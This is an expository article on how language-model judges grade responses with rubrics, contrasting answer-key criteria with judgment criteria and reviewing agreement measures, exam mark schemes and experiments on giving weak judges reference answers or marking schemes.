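# Answer-key rubrics and judgment-based criteria in grading by language models

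## Rubrics, reference answers and model judges

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with points, for grading a response. The idea comes from educational measurement, as Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. Examiners wrote rubrics so that different markers would apply the same standard. AI developers now use them to grade the output of language models, and the marker is usually another language model, called the judge. The rubric's author may be a human expert or a strong model.

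An answer-key criterion states the content that a response must contain, so a judge can apply it by comparison. A judgment criterion names a quality and leaves the judge to decide whether the response has it. For the question "What is the capital of Canada?", "states that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is an answer-key criterion, and "answers the question accurately" is a judgment criterion. To apply the first, a judge only has to find Ottawa in the response and needs no knowledge of Canada. To apply the second, it has to supply the answer itself. If it wrongly identifies Toronto as the capital, it will deny credit to a response that names Ottawa (a false rejection) and give credit to one that names Toronto (a false acceptance).

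The example comes from the prompt that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, gave to the model that wrote their rubrics. The prompt marks "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and the version that names Ottawa as a good one, and it warns that "the response must be accurate" is vague. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) repeats the pair. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, likewise advise that a criterion should name Timothée Chalamet rather than "the male lead actor" of *Dune: Part One*, because a grader would otherwise have to look the actor up. Including the answer matters when the judge is weak, meaning that it could not reliably answer the question, or assess an answer to it, without help. It hardly matters for Canada's capital, which any current model knows.

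Comparing a response with a reference answer still requires some interpretation. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, gives the grader one correct answer per question and explains what counts as a match. A response may leave out what the question already implies, and "Hyong Won Chong" counts as a match for "Hyung Won Chung".

### Reference answers and marking schemes

An author can also pass on knowledge as a reference answer, a full answer or solution that the judge uses as a model of a correct response. A marking scheme is a question-specific list of steps or points, each worth a stated number of marks. A medical question in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, shows how these differ from a rubric. The question is about the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies the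 patient's base deficit of 40 by the weight and by 0.3 to get 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, including one with a weight of 5 that requires the recommendation of about 150 and one with a weight of 4 that requires an explanation of why the first dose is partial. A marking scheme might offer one mark each for the formula, the 780 and the 150.

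A judge given only the reference answer must work out which parts of it a good response needs. The rubric specifies those parts. The marking scheme does too, but it ties the marks to the steps of one solution.

A rubric can also go well beyond the reference answer it is based on. In the same work, the reference answer to a chemistry question is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The author model turned this into seven criteria. One states which solvent dissolves more of the acid, so the judge can compare the response with it. Another requires the response to "analyze the inherent chemical properties" of the acid and the solvents, so the judge must decide what counts as a sufficient analysis. Most rubrics mix answer-key and judgment-based criteria.

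Works differ on whether a rubric includes the reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) counts the official answer as part of the rubric. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) distinguish reference solutions from official marking schemes. For school and textbook questions, they withheld the schemes from human markers so that people and models would work from the same information.

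### From verdict to score

In the simplest setup, which Tkachenko and colleagues use, the judge receives one response and one criterion and returns one word. Their judge answers YES or NO without seeing the original question, so it would have no basis for applying a criterion such as "answers the question accurately".

Zhang and colleagues send the judge the question, the response and the whole rubric together, and it returns a list of yes and no verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, calls the judge separately for each criterion, which reduces the risk that a good impression on one criterion affects the verdict on the next. The judge can answer MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS and must add a short reason. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge is instructed to explain and score every criterion, and not to add criteria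 of its own or reward length and confident wording for their own sake. Yeadon and colleagues have the judge compare a physics answer with the model solution and directly report a total, as a whole number of marks.

Where the judge gives separate verdicts, a short formula combines them. Each criterion *i* has a weight *w* and a verdict *v*, which is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

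score = (sum of *w* × *v*) / (sum of *w*)

Suppose the question also asks for the province, and the author uses the weights in *Rubricon*, where a critical criterion counts 5, a major one 3 and a minor one 1. The rubric requires a response to state that the capital is Ottawa (5), name the province as Ontario (3) and stay within one sentence (1). "The capital of Canada is Toronto, in Ontario" meets only the last two criteria and scores 4/9, or 0.44. A correct response that runs to two sentences scores 8/9, or 0.89. If the author thinks 0.44 is too high, they can add a penalty, such as −2 for naming any other city as the capital. Under the *Autorubric* formula, the penalty reduces the numerator but not the denominator, so the Toronto response falls to 2/9, or 0.22.

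The score depends on the rubric author's weights as well as the judge's verdicts. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 rubrics written by human experts and found that 10 put more weight on the less essential criteria. A language model playing expert roles decided which criteria were essential, so the count is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

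The choice of criteria matters at least as much. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two answers to a diagnostic question tied at 18 points out of 20 because both named the right disease and met the same basic criteria. The model that wrote the rubric then revised it, adding criteria that included one on urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the same answers scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

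### Why the author and the judge are different models

Writing a rubric is slow and expensive. Tkachenko and colleagues note that a dataset with expert rubrics can take hundreds of physicians or bankers to produce. Each verdict from a model applying the rubric costs little, but grading can require many verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues, who use rubric scores as rewards in training, sample 16 responses to each question, and their rubrics average 7.5 criteria. If the judge checks every criterion separately, it gives an average of 120 verdicts each time a question comes up. Developers therefore use a strong model or an expert to write the rubric and a cheaper model to apply it.

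| Work | Author of the rubrics | Main judge or judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | o3-mini and GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 mini |
| Lin | GPT-5.6 Sol, from published examination papers | GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 |

A cheaper judge is not necessarily less accurate. Tkachenko and colleagues compared four judges with human experts on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs. With their prompt, GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts at least as well as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three research assistants with two judges, one of which cost five to six times less than the other, and both judges produced the same ranking.

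Besides saving money, answer-key rubrics may help people oversee advanced models. Overseers will increasingly want to grade answers that no cheap judge, and perhaps no available human, could assess unaided. If someone who knows the answer writes it into the criteria, a weak judge may still be able to grade a much stronger model's response. Tkachenko and colleagues already do this in part, since some of the responses they grade come from newer and stronger models than either the criteria's author or the judge. But the difficulty shifts to the author, who can't write the key without knowing the answer. It is also unclear how weak the judge can be. Lin points out that the cheap judges in the experiment are small only compared with the frontier models in their own families, and that the results don't show how much smaller models would perform.

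A rubric's author can know more than the judge because it is a more capable model or because it has been given the answer. Gunjal and colleagues tested the two separately by training a model on rubrics from different authors and scoring it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. With rubrics written without reference answers, the model scored 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 31.9% when the small Qwen-7B did. With rubrics from o3-mini, it scored 32.4% when o3-mini had no reference answers and 35.9% when it had them. In this one experiment, giving the author reference answers raised the score at least as much as using a more capable author did.

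### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its marks with human marks, but no single measure is enough, as a small example shows. Yeadon and colleagues imagine five essays with human marks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker who gives the same five marks in reverse order. The table adds two imaginary judges, one that gives every essay two marks more than the human mark and one that gives every essay 16.

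| Judge | Marks | Mean absolute error | Average signed error | Rank correlation | ICC with the human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 14, 16, 18, 20, 22 | 2.0 | +2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Flat | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 2.4 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 4.8 | 0 | −1 | below 0 |

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the difference between the judge's marks and the human marks, whether the judge marks too high or too low. Researchers often divide it by the marks available so that errors on one-mark and ten-mark questions can be compared. In the table, the generous judge and the flat judge have nearly the same MAE, even though the generous judge puts every essay in the right order and the flat judge's marks don't distinguish better essays from worse ones.

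Rank correlation measures only how well the judge's ranking of the responses matches the humans' ranking. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Generosity doesn't affect it, so the generous judge gets a 1.

A model judge over-scores systematically when its marks are higher than human marks on average. Such a judge can still rank work well. On a set of 100 chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.170 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.810. Over-scoring does more harm when it is uneven, because a constant surplus is easy to subtract. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports a mild case in which several models over-marked handwritten solutions mainly where the human grade was low,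 which narrows the gap between weak and strong work.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. An ICC of 1 means the judges are interchangeable, while 0 means the score depends on who graded, not the answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) rates values below 0.50 as poor, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 as good and anything higher as excellent. In Lin's main experiment, which used six judges, the answer accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores and the judge for 0.2%. Most of the rest came from particular judges disagreeing over particular answers.

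Researchers can also calculate an ICC for a single judge that grades the same responses many times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports ICCs of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini over 50 repetitions. With that much noise, the difference between an 8 and a 9 from a single grading is not evidence that one response is better.

A low ICC does not always mean that judges disagree more than usual. Lin's judges reached only 0.466 on six questions, mostly essays and translations, for which the examiners had published no criteria. The judges differed from one another about as much as they did on questions with detailed criteria, but they scored all the answers so similarly that this disagreement made up a large share of the total variation. A high ICC does not show that the scores are correct, because judges can agree and all be wrong. Lin had no human marks for comparison, so added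 two answer sheets whose correct scores were known. The empty sheet scored zero every time, and the sheet with the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks.

Human marks are not always a reliable standard either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a rubric from the Thai bar examination that covers both the correctness of the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. Graders have a reference answer only for correctness. On the disputed answers, the three human graders agreed about correctness but disagreed about the reasoning. One candidate's answer received 1, 7 and 8 points from the humans, and 5.5, 6 and 5.5 from three model judges. The error of a judge that gave 5.5 therefore ranges from 1.5 to 4.5 points, depending on which examiner's mark is the standard.

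## What makes a criterion an answer key

A criterion is an answer key if a grader who reads well, but can't answer the question or look it up, could apply it by comparing its text with the response. The criterion that names Ottawa passes this test. "Answers the question accurately" fails it, so it is a judgment criterion.

A grader sometimes needs to know the subject to see that a response matches a criterion. Suppose a criterion gives a formula as *n*(*n* + 1)/2 and a response gives "the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*". The two are equal, but a grader who knows no algebra would not give the mark. A criterion can therefore pass the test for most responses and fail it for one that states the right answer in an unusual form.

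### How much a criterion leaves to the judge

Criteria also differ in how much they leave to the judge. The table orders some invented criteria on this basis for a question from the GCSE, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils have to calculate a firm's weekly wage bill for eight mechanics, each employed for forty hours at £11 an hour. The answer is £3,520. *Improving the Quality of GCSE Assessment* (Pollitt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2008), a study of 1,913 exam items, discusses the question.

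| What the criterion covers | Example | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | "Gives £3,520" | Find the figure |
| Required fact | "States that each mechanic works forty hours" | Recognise the fact in other words |
| Step of the expected derivation | "Multiplies 40 by 11 to get £440 per mechanic" | Find the step, perhaps in other notation |
| Intermediate result reachable by any method | "Shows, by any valid method, that one mechanic earns £440" | Find the result and check the method |
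| Validity of the argument | "Each calculation is correct and justified" | Follow the working and notice errors |
| Overall quality | "Is a good solution" | Decide what matters and how much |

A grader who couldn't do the sum could still apply the criteria for the final answer, the fact and the expected step. The criterion for an intermediate result is part answer key and part judgment, because the grader could look for £440 but couldn't tell whether unfamiliar working justifies it. The grader couldn't judge validity or overall quality.

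The official scheme gives one mark for 440 × 8 and one for 3,520, so it follows a single derivation. Pollitt and colleagues imagine a pupil who adds up the hours first, gets 340 instead of 320, and writes 340 × 11 = 3,740. A marker can't tell from the scheme how to score this answer. Accepting any method of reaching £440 wouldn't help, because this pupil's method never produces that figure.

The criteria are ordered by how much knowledge a judge has to supply, not by how likely it is to make a mistake. Any current model can check this arithmetic, so it could apply even the validity criterion reliably here, though it might not for a hard proof.

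### Four neighbouring distinctions

Most answer-key criteria apply to only one question, but a criterion written for one question can still leave the decision to the judge. In another item that Pollitt and colleagues discuss, pupils sketch a way to make a particular clock stand on a table. They can earn up to two marks for "Some form of stand/support", and the marker has to decide which drawings would work. A general criterion can also be an answer key. For example, "Tells the reader to consult a lawyer" could apply to every question in a legal test, and a judge can check it without knowing any law.

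A yes-or-no criterion is not necessarily an answer key either. Chen and colleagues call a criterion atomic if the judge only has to decide whether something is true of the response, not to what degree. This simplifies the verdict but doesn't give the judge any knowledge. For example, factual accuracy is a yes-or-no criterion in Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, but the judge has to know the facts to apply it. Gemini-3-Flash matched the reference label for 87% of the conversations on factual accuracy, and for only 38% to 58% on the four graded criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness. But an exact match is harder when there are more labels, and the judge came within one step of the reference label 85% to 93% of the time on the graded criteria.

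An answer key can also award partial credit. One GCSE mark scheme offers two marks for defining deforestation, and a marker who had never heard of deforestation could apply it. "Removing trees" earns one mark, and "The complete clearance of a forest area by cutting down or burning trees" earns both, because a full definition has to refer to scale.

Splitting a rubric into separate items doesn't make the items answer keys. A teacher who scores an essay separately for coherence, originality and structure makes three judgments instead of one. Conversely, the grader in *AA-Omniscience* gives a single verdict on the whole response, but reaches it by comparing the response with a stated answer.

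Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence that the content of a criterion affects how often judges agree, even when the format stays the same. In their comparison of research assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash served as judges and applied 931 criteria, all question-specific, itemised and binary. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts for criteria about critical analysis, and on 14% to 15% for criteria about enumeration and depth. The comparison is rough because the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword into overlapping groups, and because depth is itself partly a matter of judgment.

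The last distinction, between process and outcome, does not determine whether a criterion is an answer key. Chen and colleagues explain that developers use process-level rubrics to catch spurious reasoning, where a model reaches the right answer by faulty logic. Such rubrics do not always need an expert judge. For example, "uses the pigeonhole principle" is a process criterion and also an answer key. A grader who could never have found the proof can still see whether a response argues that, with more objects than boxes, at least two objects must share a box. The same grader may not notice that the response has miscounted the boxes, so the criterion is a weak defence against spurious reasoning. Outcome criteria can require a great deal of judgment, as "reaches a safe recommendation" does for a medical question.

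### A marking scheme for an olympiad proof

Real marking schemes mix several levels of the scale. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The scheme is from ProofBench, the paper's set of 145 competition problems and 435 model-written proofs marked by experts. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the ProofBench schemes from reference solutions.

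The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and *P*(0) ≠ 0. For some *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that *P* has a root that is not a real number. The reference solution derives a contradiction from the assumption that all the roots are real:

1. Any *k* + 1 of the factors of *P* form a smaller polynomial with the same properties, so it is enough to treat the case *n* = *k* + 1. Write *P* as (*x* + *r*₁)(*x* + *r*₂)…(*x* + *r*ₙ). Leaving out one factor at a time gives *n* polynomials *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ of degree *k*. Each divides *P*, so each has a zero coefficient.
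2. The leading and constant coefficients are not zero, which leaves *n* − 2 positions for the zeros. There are *n* polynomials, so by the pigeonhole principle two of them, say *P*₁ and *P*₂, have a zero in the same position, the coefficient of *x*ᵐ.
3. Let *Q* be the product of the factors that *P*₁ and *P*₂ share, with coefficients *b*. Then *r*₂*b*ₘ + *b*ₘ₋₁ = 0 and *r*₁*b*ₘ + *b*ₘ₋₁ = 0. Since *r*₁ and *r*₂ differ, *b*ₘ and *b*ₘ₋₁ must both be zero.
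4. A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have roots that are all real and distinct. But the roots of *Q* are real and distinct, which is a contradiction.

The reference solution gives two proofs of the lemma in step 4. One uses Rolle's theorem, by which the derivative has a root between any two roots of the polynomial. The other uses Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of real roots based on the number of sign changes in the coefficients.

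The scheme awards marks for these four steps, limits or reduces the total for certain faults, and lists things that earn nothing.

| Part of the scheme | Effect | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the problem to *n* = *k* + 1 and sets it up | 1 mark | Step of the expected derivation |
| Alternatively, proves the case *k* = 1 completely | 1 mark | Validity of the argument, in an easy case |
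| Applies the pigeonhole principle to *n* polynomials and *n* − 2 positions | 2 marks | Step of the expected derivation |
| Deduces the two consecutive zeros from the stated equations | 2 marks | Step of the expected derivation |
| Proves the lemma by Rolle or Descartes | 2 marks, or 1 if partial | Validity of the argument, for two named methods |
| Doesn't justify the reduction | At most 6 | Validity of the argument |
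| Has a flawed lemma | At most 5 | Validity of the argument |
| Stops after the pigeonhole step | At most 3 | Step of the expected derivation |
| Has a minor gap, such as not using *r*₁ ≠ *r*₂ | 1 mark off | Validity of the argument, but the named gap is an expected step |
| Assumes a special case without justification | No credit | Validity of the argument |
| Merely states theorems | No credit | Validity of the argument |
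| Gives only specific examples | No credit | Validity of the argument, though usually easy to see |
| Notes that *P*(0) ≠ 0 makes the roots nonzero | No credit | Required fact, here one that earns nothing |

Five of the seven marks are for steps of one specific proof, and a grader who couldn't solve the problem could award most of them by comparing the response with that proof. Grading the lemma and most of the deductions requires someone who can follow the mathematics. A judge that only matches steps would therefore tend to give too many marks to a response that contains all four steps but has an error in one.

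Small decisions can change the total. A response with a partial proof of the lemma and everything else correct earns 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. If the judge considers the lemma flawed rather than incomplete, the total is capped at 5.

The scheme also mistakenly gives *P*ᵢ = (*x* + *r*ᵢ)*Q*, when under the reference solution's definitions *P*₁ is (*x* + *r*₂)*Q* and *P*₂ is (*x* + *r*₁)*Q*. Someone who understands the proof will see at once that swapping the two roots doesn't affect the argument, but a judge that relies on comparing answers with the scheme could mark a correct equation as wrong.

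Ma and colleagues had experts review the schemes, and they considered about 85% reasonable and of high quality. When the experts marked the proofs, they treated each scheme as a detailed account of the expected solution rather than a rigid checklist, so that they could credit other valid methods. This was possible because they could assess a proof without the scheme, which weak judges can't do. All six model judges in the study still came closer to the expert marks with a scheme than with no reference material.

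### Self-contained criteria

Criteria should be self-contained, so that a judge can check them without a search. This is why a criterion should name Ottawa or Timothée Chalamet. Chen and colleagues similarly define a rubric's criteria as verifiable, meaning that different judges can apply each one independently and get the same result. They also describe fact-checking rubrics that have the judge compare a response with an external knowledge base. The criteria in these rubrics are not self-contained, but they can work if the judge has access to the knowledge base.

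An author who follows the rule that criteria must be self-contained will usually write answer keys. For example, to make "gives the correct deadline for filing the claim" self-contained, the author has to add the deadline. The result, "states that the deadline is six years", is an answer key. It still tests for the correct deadline, as the author intended, provided the author has the right figure.

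"The reasoning is valid" has no missing fact for an author to add. To make it checkable by comparison, the author has to list the steps that valid reasoning would contain, and these will usually be the steps the author has in mind. The list may be easier to apply, but it tests for something other than validity. A valid proof that uses another method would fail, and a muddled proof that includes the listed steps might pass even if its reasoning is invalid.

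Narrowing a criterion does not necessarily make it self-contained. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, a model splits any criterion that more than two of the sample responses satisfy, treating it as too broad to separate good responses from better ones. The average rubric grows from 7.4 criteria to about 20. But if "recommends appropriate treatment" were split into "recommends an appropriate drug" and "recommends an appropriate dose", the judge would still need the medical knowledge to tell which drug and dose are appropriate. The criteria would have to name the drug and the dose to supply that knowledge.

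### Points, levels and unexpected answers in examining

Examiners have long worked with a similar contrast. AQA, an English exam board, advises teachers to use objective mark schemes for multiple-choice questions, points-based schemes for more constrained questions and levels-based schemes for open ones. A points-based scheme lists the points that earn marks. Bramley (2008) explains in *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* that a levels-based scheme describes several levels of response, each worth a band of marks, and the examiner chooses the best fit. In an example from Spalding's *Return of the mark scheme*, the bottom level is "simple statements showing limited range of knowledge", and the top level requires an informed argument and a balance of ideas. Marking by levels depends mainly on the examiner's judgment, according to *The usefulness of detailed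 marks within the levels*.

Points-based mark schemes correspond roughly to answer-key criteria, and levels-based schemes to judgment criteria. Bramley cites an earlier finding that markers agreed more on objective items than on points-based or levels-based ones. The type of scheme may not be the reason, because less constrained questions also tend to carry more marks and need longer answers.

The correspondence is only rough because a points-based scheme can still leave a lot to the marker's judgment. Pollitt and colleagues found many lists that end with a phrase such as "Any other relevant answer" and give no guidance on what makes an answer relevant. They rank schemes by how well each one helps markers deal with a question's outcome space, the set of all possible responses, including ones the examiner didn't expect. Ahmed and Pollitt (2011) later presented a general version of this ranking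 for other subjects and countries in *Improving Marking Quality through a Taxonomy of Mark Schemes*.

Among mark schemes for short written answers, a single model answer ranks lowest. A list of good answers is better, and a list of both good and poor answers is better still. A rule that separates good answers from poor ones ranks highest, because markers can apply it to answers that nobody predicted. One scheme for a question about hardwoods used in toys accepts only "beech", although other answers are correct. By contrast, a scheme for the meaning of "renewable source of energy" gives the mark to any simple statement that means "doesn't run out".

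The energy rule is an answer key by the test above, because someone who didn't know the term could use the rule to accept the answer "we can keep using it for ever". An answer key can therefore state the idea that earns the mark instead of listing exact answers, even when it is written for a weak judge. Other rules of this type take more knowledge to apply. A geography scheme awards two or three marks for "A clear distinction between land and sea heating", and the marker has to decide how clear the distinction must be.

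The comparison with exams has limits. Human markers usually know the subject, and a mark scheme mainly helps them mark consistently. If a pupil names a suitable hardwood that is not on the list, a human marker can recognise it, but a weak judge model may not. Examiners can also change the question. Pollitt and colleagues advise them to decide which answers they want and write the mark scheme before they word the question. Someone writing a rubric for real users' requests cannot change the requests.

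### Sadler's case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that no fixed list of criteria can fully capture the quality of complex student work. The argument concerns essays, designs, performances and other tasks with no single best response. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had earlier compiled more than 50 from published lists, and even that collection was incomplete. Any usable rubric includes only a small sample of the possible criteria, so it will miss important features of some work.

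A marker may then notice a crucial quality that is missing from the list. Giving credit for it would break the implicit agreement with students that only the announced criteria count, but ignoring it would produce the wrong grade. Sadler describes markers who avoid this problem by adjusting the scores on individual criteria until the total matches their overall impression. Some qualities may also be impossible to put into words.

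Adding up the scores also lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on any other, even where a marker would treat the weakness as decisive. Polished presentation, for instance, shouldn't make up for barely addressing the task. A sum also leaves out combinations of qualities, and even six criteria have 15 possible pairs. Sadler proposes checking a set of criteria by looking for outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, and for mediocre work that does. If either turns up, the criteria are not sufficient.

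This evidence comes from conversations with academics and from earlier research on judgment, and Sadler doesn't measure how often the problems occur. The article also reports that overall impressions can be unreliable, because a marker's grade for one piece of work can depend on the quality of the work just before it and on what the marker knows about the student.

Sadler's argument applies to answer keys only in that an author writes the list before seeing the response, so a good response can have merits that the list leaves out. Sadler criticises preset judgment criteria such as coherence and originality, and excludes test items with a correct answer, so the argument doesn't count against a criterion such as "states that the capital is Ottawa".

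Sadler's preferred remedy, better use of holistic judgment, also depends on an expert marker. Sadler defines a qualitative judgment as one that can't be reduced to "a set of measures or formal procedures that a non-expert could apply". Answer-key criteria are meant to give a non-expert such a procedure. If a task does require qualitative judgment, a weak judge will do badly with a fixed list of criteria and probably worse without one.

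### Rules and standards in law

Whoever writes an answer-key criterion decides what satisfies it before any response arrives. With a judgment criterion, the judge decides after reading the response. This resembles the legal distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, and a court decides what a standard requires afterwards.

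Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, adds that the amount of detail in a law is separate from when someone supplies that detail. The same is true of rubrics. A long description of good clinical reasoning for one patient can leave every difficult decision to the judge, while the short criterion "states that the capital is Ottawa" leaves almost none.

Rules can also be overinclusive or underinclusive. A speed limit forbids fast but safe driving on an empty road and allows dangerous driving within the limit in thick fog. Similarly, a criterion that requires the pigeonhole principle denies credit to a valid proof that doesn't use it and may give credit to a proof that misuses it. Kaplow compares laws partly by the resources needed to formulate and apply them. This comparison also fits grading, where a rubric that takes a lot of work to write can make many later verdicts easy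 to reach.

The analogy with law fails because a model judge may lack a court's competence. Courts have the training and authority to decide, within limits, what a standard means. A model judge's decision doesn't change the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, and a weak judge that has to supply the answer itself can get it wrong. Courts also build on earlier decisions, so a vague standard can become more definite over time. A model judge's verdict on one response doesn't affect its verdict on the next unless someone adds it to the rubric or the prompt.

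## How much of the author's knowledge each form gives a weak judge

### The transfer argument

Giving a weak judge an answer key should make the verdict depend much less on the judge's ability if the author knows the answer, the criterion states it, and comparing a response with a stated answer takes less skill than working out the answer.

In an example with invented figures, two judges mark correct responses to a hard question. The weak judge can answer the question itself 40% of the time, and the strong judge 90%. Given an answer to compare with, they recognise a matching response 95% and 99% of the time. Without a key, each judge has to rely on its own answer, so the weak judge credits about 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of the correct responses and the strong judge 0.90 × 0.99 = 89%. With a key, they credit 95% and 99%, so the gap between them shrinks from 51 percentage points to 4.

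The remaining 4 points come from the difference in how well the two judges match responses to the key. If the weak judge recognised only half of the matching responses, it would credit only that half, even with the key. If both judges could already answer the question, the key would make almost no difference. A key should therefore help most when the judge can't answer the question but reads well enough to compare a response with the key.

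A judgment criterion gives the judge less of the author's knowledge than an answer key does. For the question about sodium bicarbonate, a judge given the criterion "recommends an appropriate first dose" knows to check the dose as well as the calculation, but it has to know already that 150 milliequivalents is appropriate and 780 is dangerous.

### Removing the key from examination questions

Lin tested the argument on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations held between 2024 and 2026. The questions cover eight subjects, carry 1 to 25 marks each, and ask for short answers, essays or drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the official answers and marking criteria from the published papers. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, then answered the questions, producing six answer sheets. The same six model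 settings served as judges. Each graded all six sheets, including its own, plus an empty sheet and a sheet of official answers. They graded every sheet three times, for a total of 3,456 marks.

More reasoning raised the average score of Luna's answers from 0.790 of full marks at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, but didn't improve Sonnet 5's answers. It had almost no effect on grading, changing the average mark by 0.001 when Luna was the judge and by 0.004 when Sonnet 5 was. This is consistent with the judge accounting for only 0.2% of the variation in scores.

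More expensive judges made no difference either. Lin had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 grade every sheet at the same three levels of effort. Their marks differed from the cheap judges' consensus by 0.030 to 0.039 of full marks on average. That is within the range for the cheap judges, each of which differed from the consensus of the other five by 0.023 to 0.042.

These results fit the transfer argument, but they would look the same if every judge could grade the answers unaided. To separate the two explanations, Lin removed parts of the rubrics for twelve of the questions. The ICC was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. With neither the answer nor the criteria, it fell to 0.628.

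Without the official answers, the judges also became more generous, by 0.074 of full marks. Yet they gave the sheet of official answers only 0.957 on average, so they were now taking marks off correct answers too. The judges had to work out some of the answers themselves, and reasoning effort mattered again. At low effort, Luna's marks were 0.143 away from the consensus the judges had reached with the full rubric, and at high effort they were 0.114 away.

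The same model can be a weak judge of one question and a strong judge of another, so losing the key did not affect all questions equally. Lin measured how far apart the judges placed the six writers' answers to each question. Without the official answer, this spread was 108% of its original size on a mathematics question and 102% on a civics question. On questions that a judge could check only against the key, it fell to between 30% and 36%. A judge that can solve the mathematics question doesn't need the official answer. When a judge can't tell which answer the examiners wanted, it gives good and bad answers similar marks.

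The evidence from these ablations is thin. Three of the twelve questions, all writing tasks, have no official answer, so the judges had nothing left once Lin removed the criteria. Only the other nine questions test what an official answer contributes. The figures on spread come from the five questions on which the writers' scores differed clearly. Their median fell to 68%, so at most two of the five can have dropped to between 30% and 36%.

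Lin also didn't test the criteria without the official answer. The experiment shows that the criteria add little once the judge has the answer, but they might have included enough of the answer to replace it. Without human marks, the ICCs measure only agreement among the judges.

### Grading proofs with different materials

ProofBench has expert marks, so Ma and colleagues could measure how accurate judges were as well as how much they agreed. They gave six judges the same 435 proofs under four conditions: with the problem alone, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, and with both. They later tested two more open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) on the 0–7 scale.

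| Judge | Problem alone | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.631 | 1.860 | 1.351 | 1.531 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |
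| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.945 | 3.194 | 3.189 | 3.212 |

With the problem alone, GPT-4o's error was 1.321 marks larger than o3's. Adding the marking scheme narrowed this gap by 43%, to 0.758 marks. But the scheme reduced both judges' errors by nearly the same proportion, so GPT-4o's error only fell from 1.8 to 1.7 times o3's. GPT-4o with the scheme was still less accurate than o3 without it.

DeepSeek-R1 fits the transfer argument much better. The scheme cut its gap to o3 by 80%, from 1.162 to 0.229, and made it more accurate than o3 working from the problem alone. Llama-3.1-70B's gap only fell from 2.265 to 2.120, and nearly all of its remaining error came from giving too many marks. In terms of the earlier calculation, the scheme seems to have given DeepSeek-R1 an answer it lacked, while Llama-3.1-70B seems to have been unable to use one.

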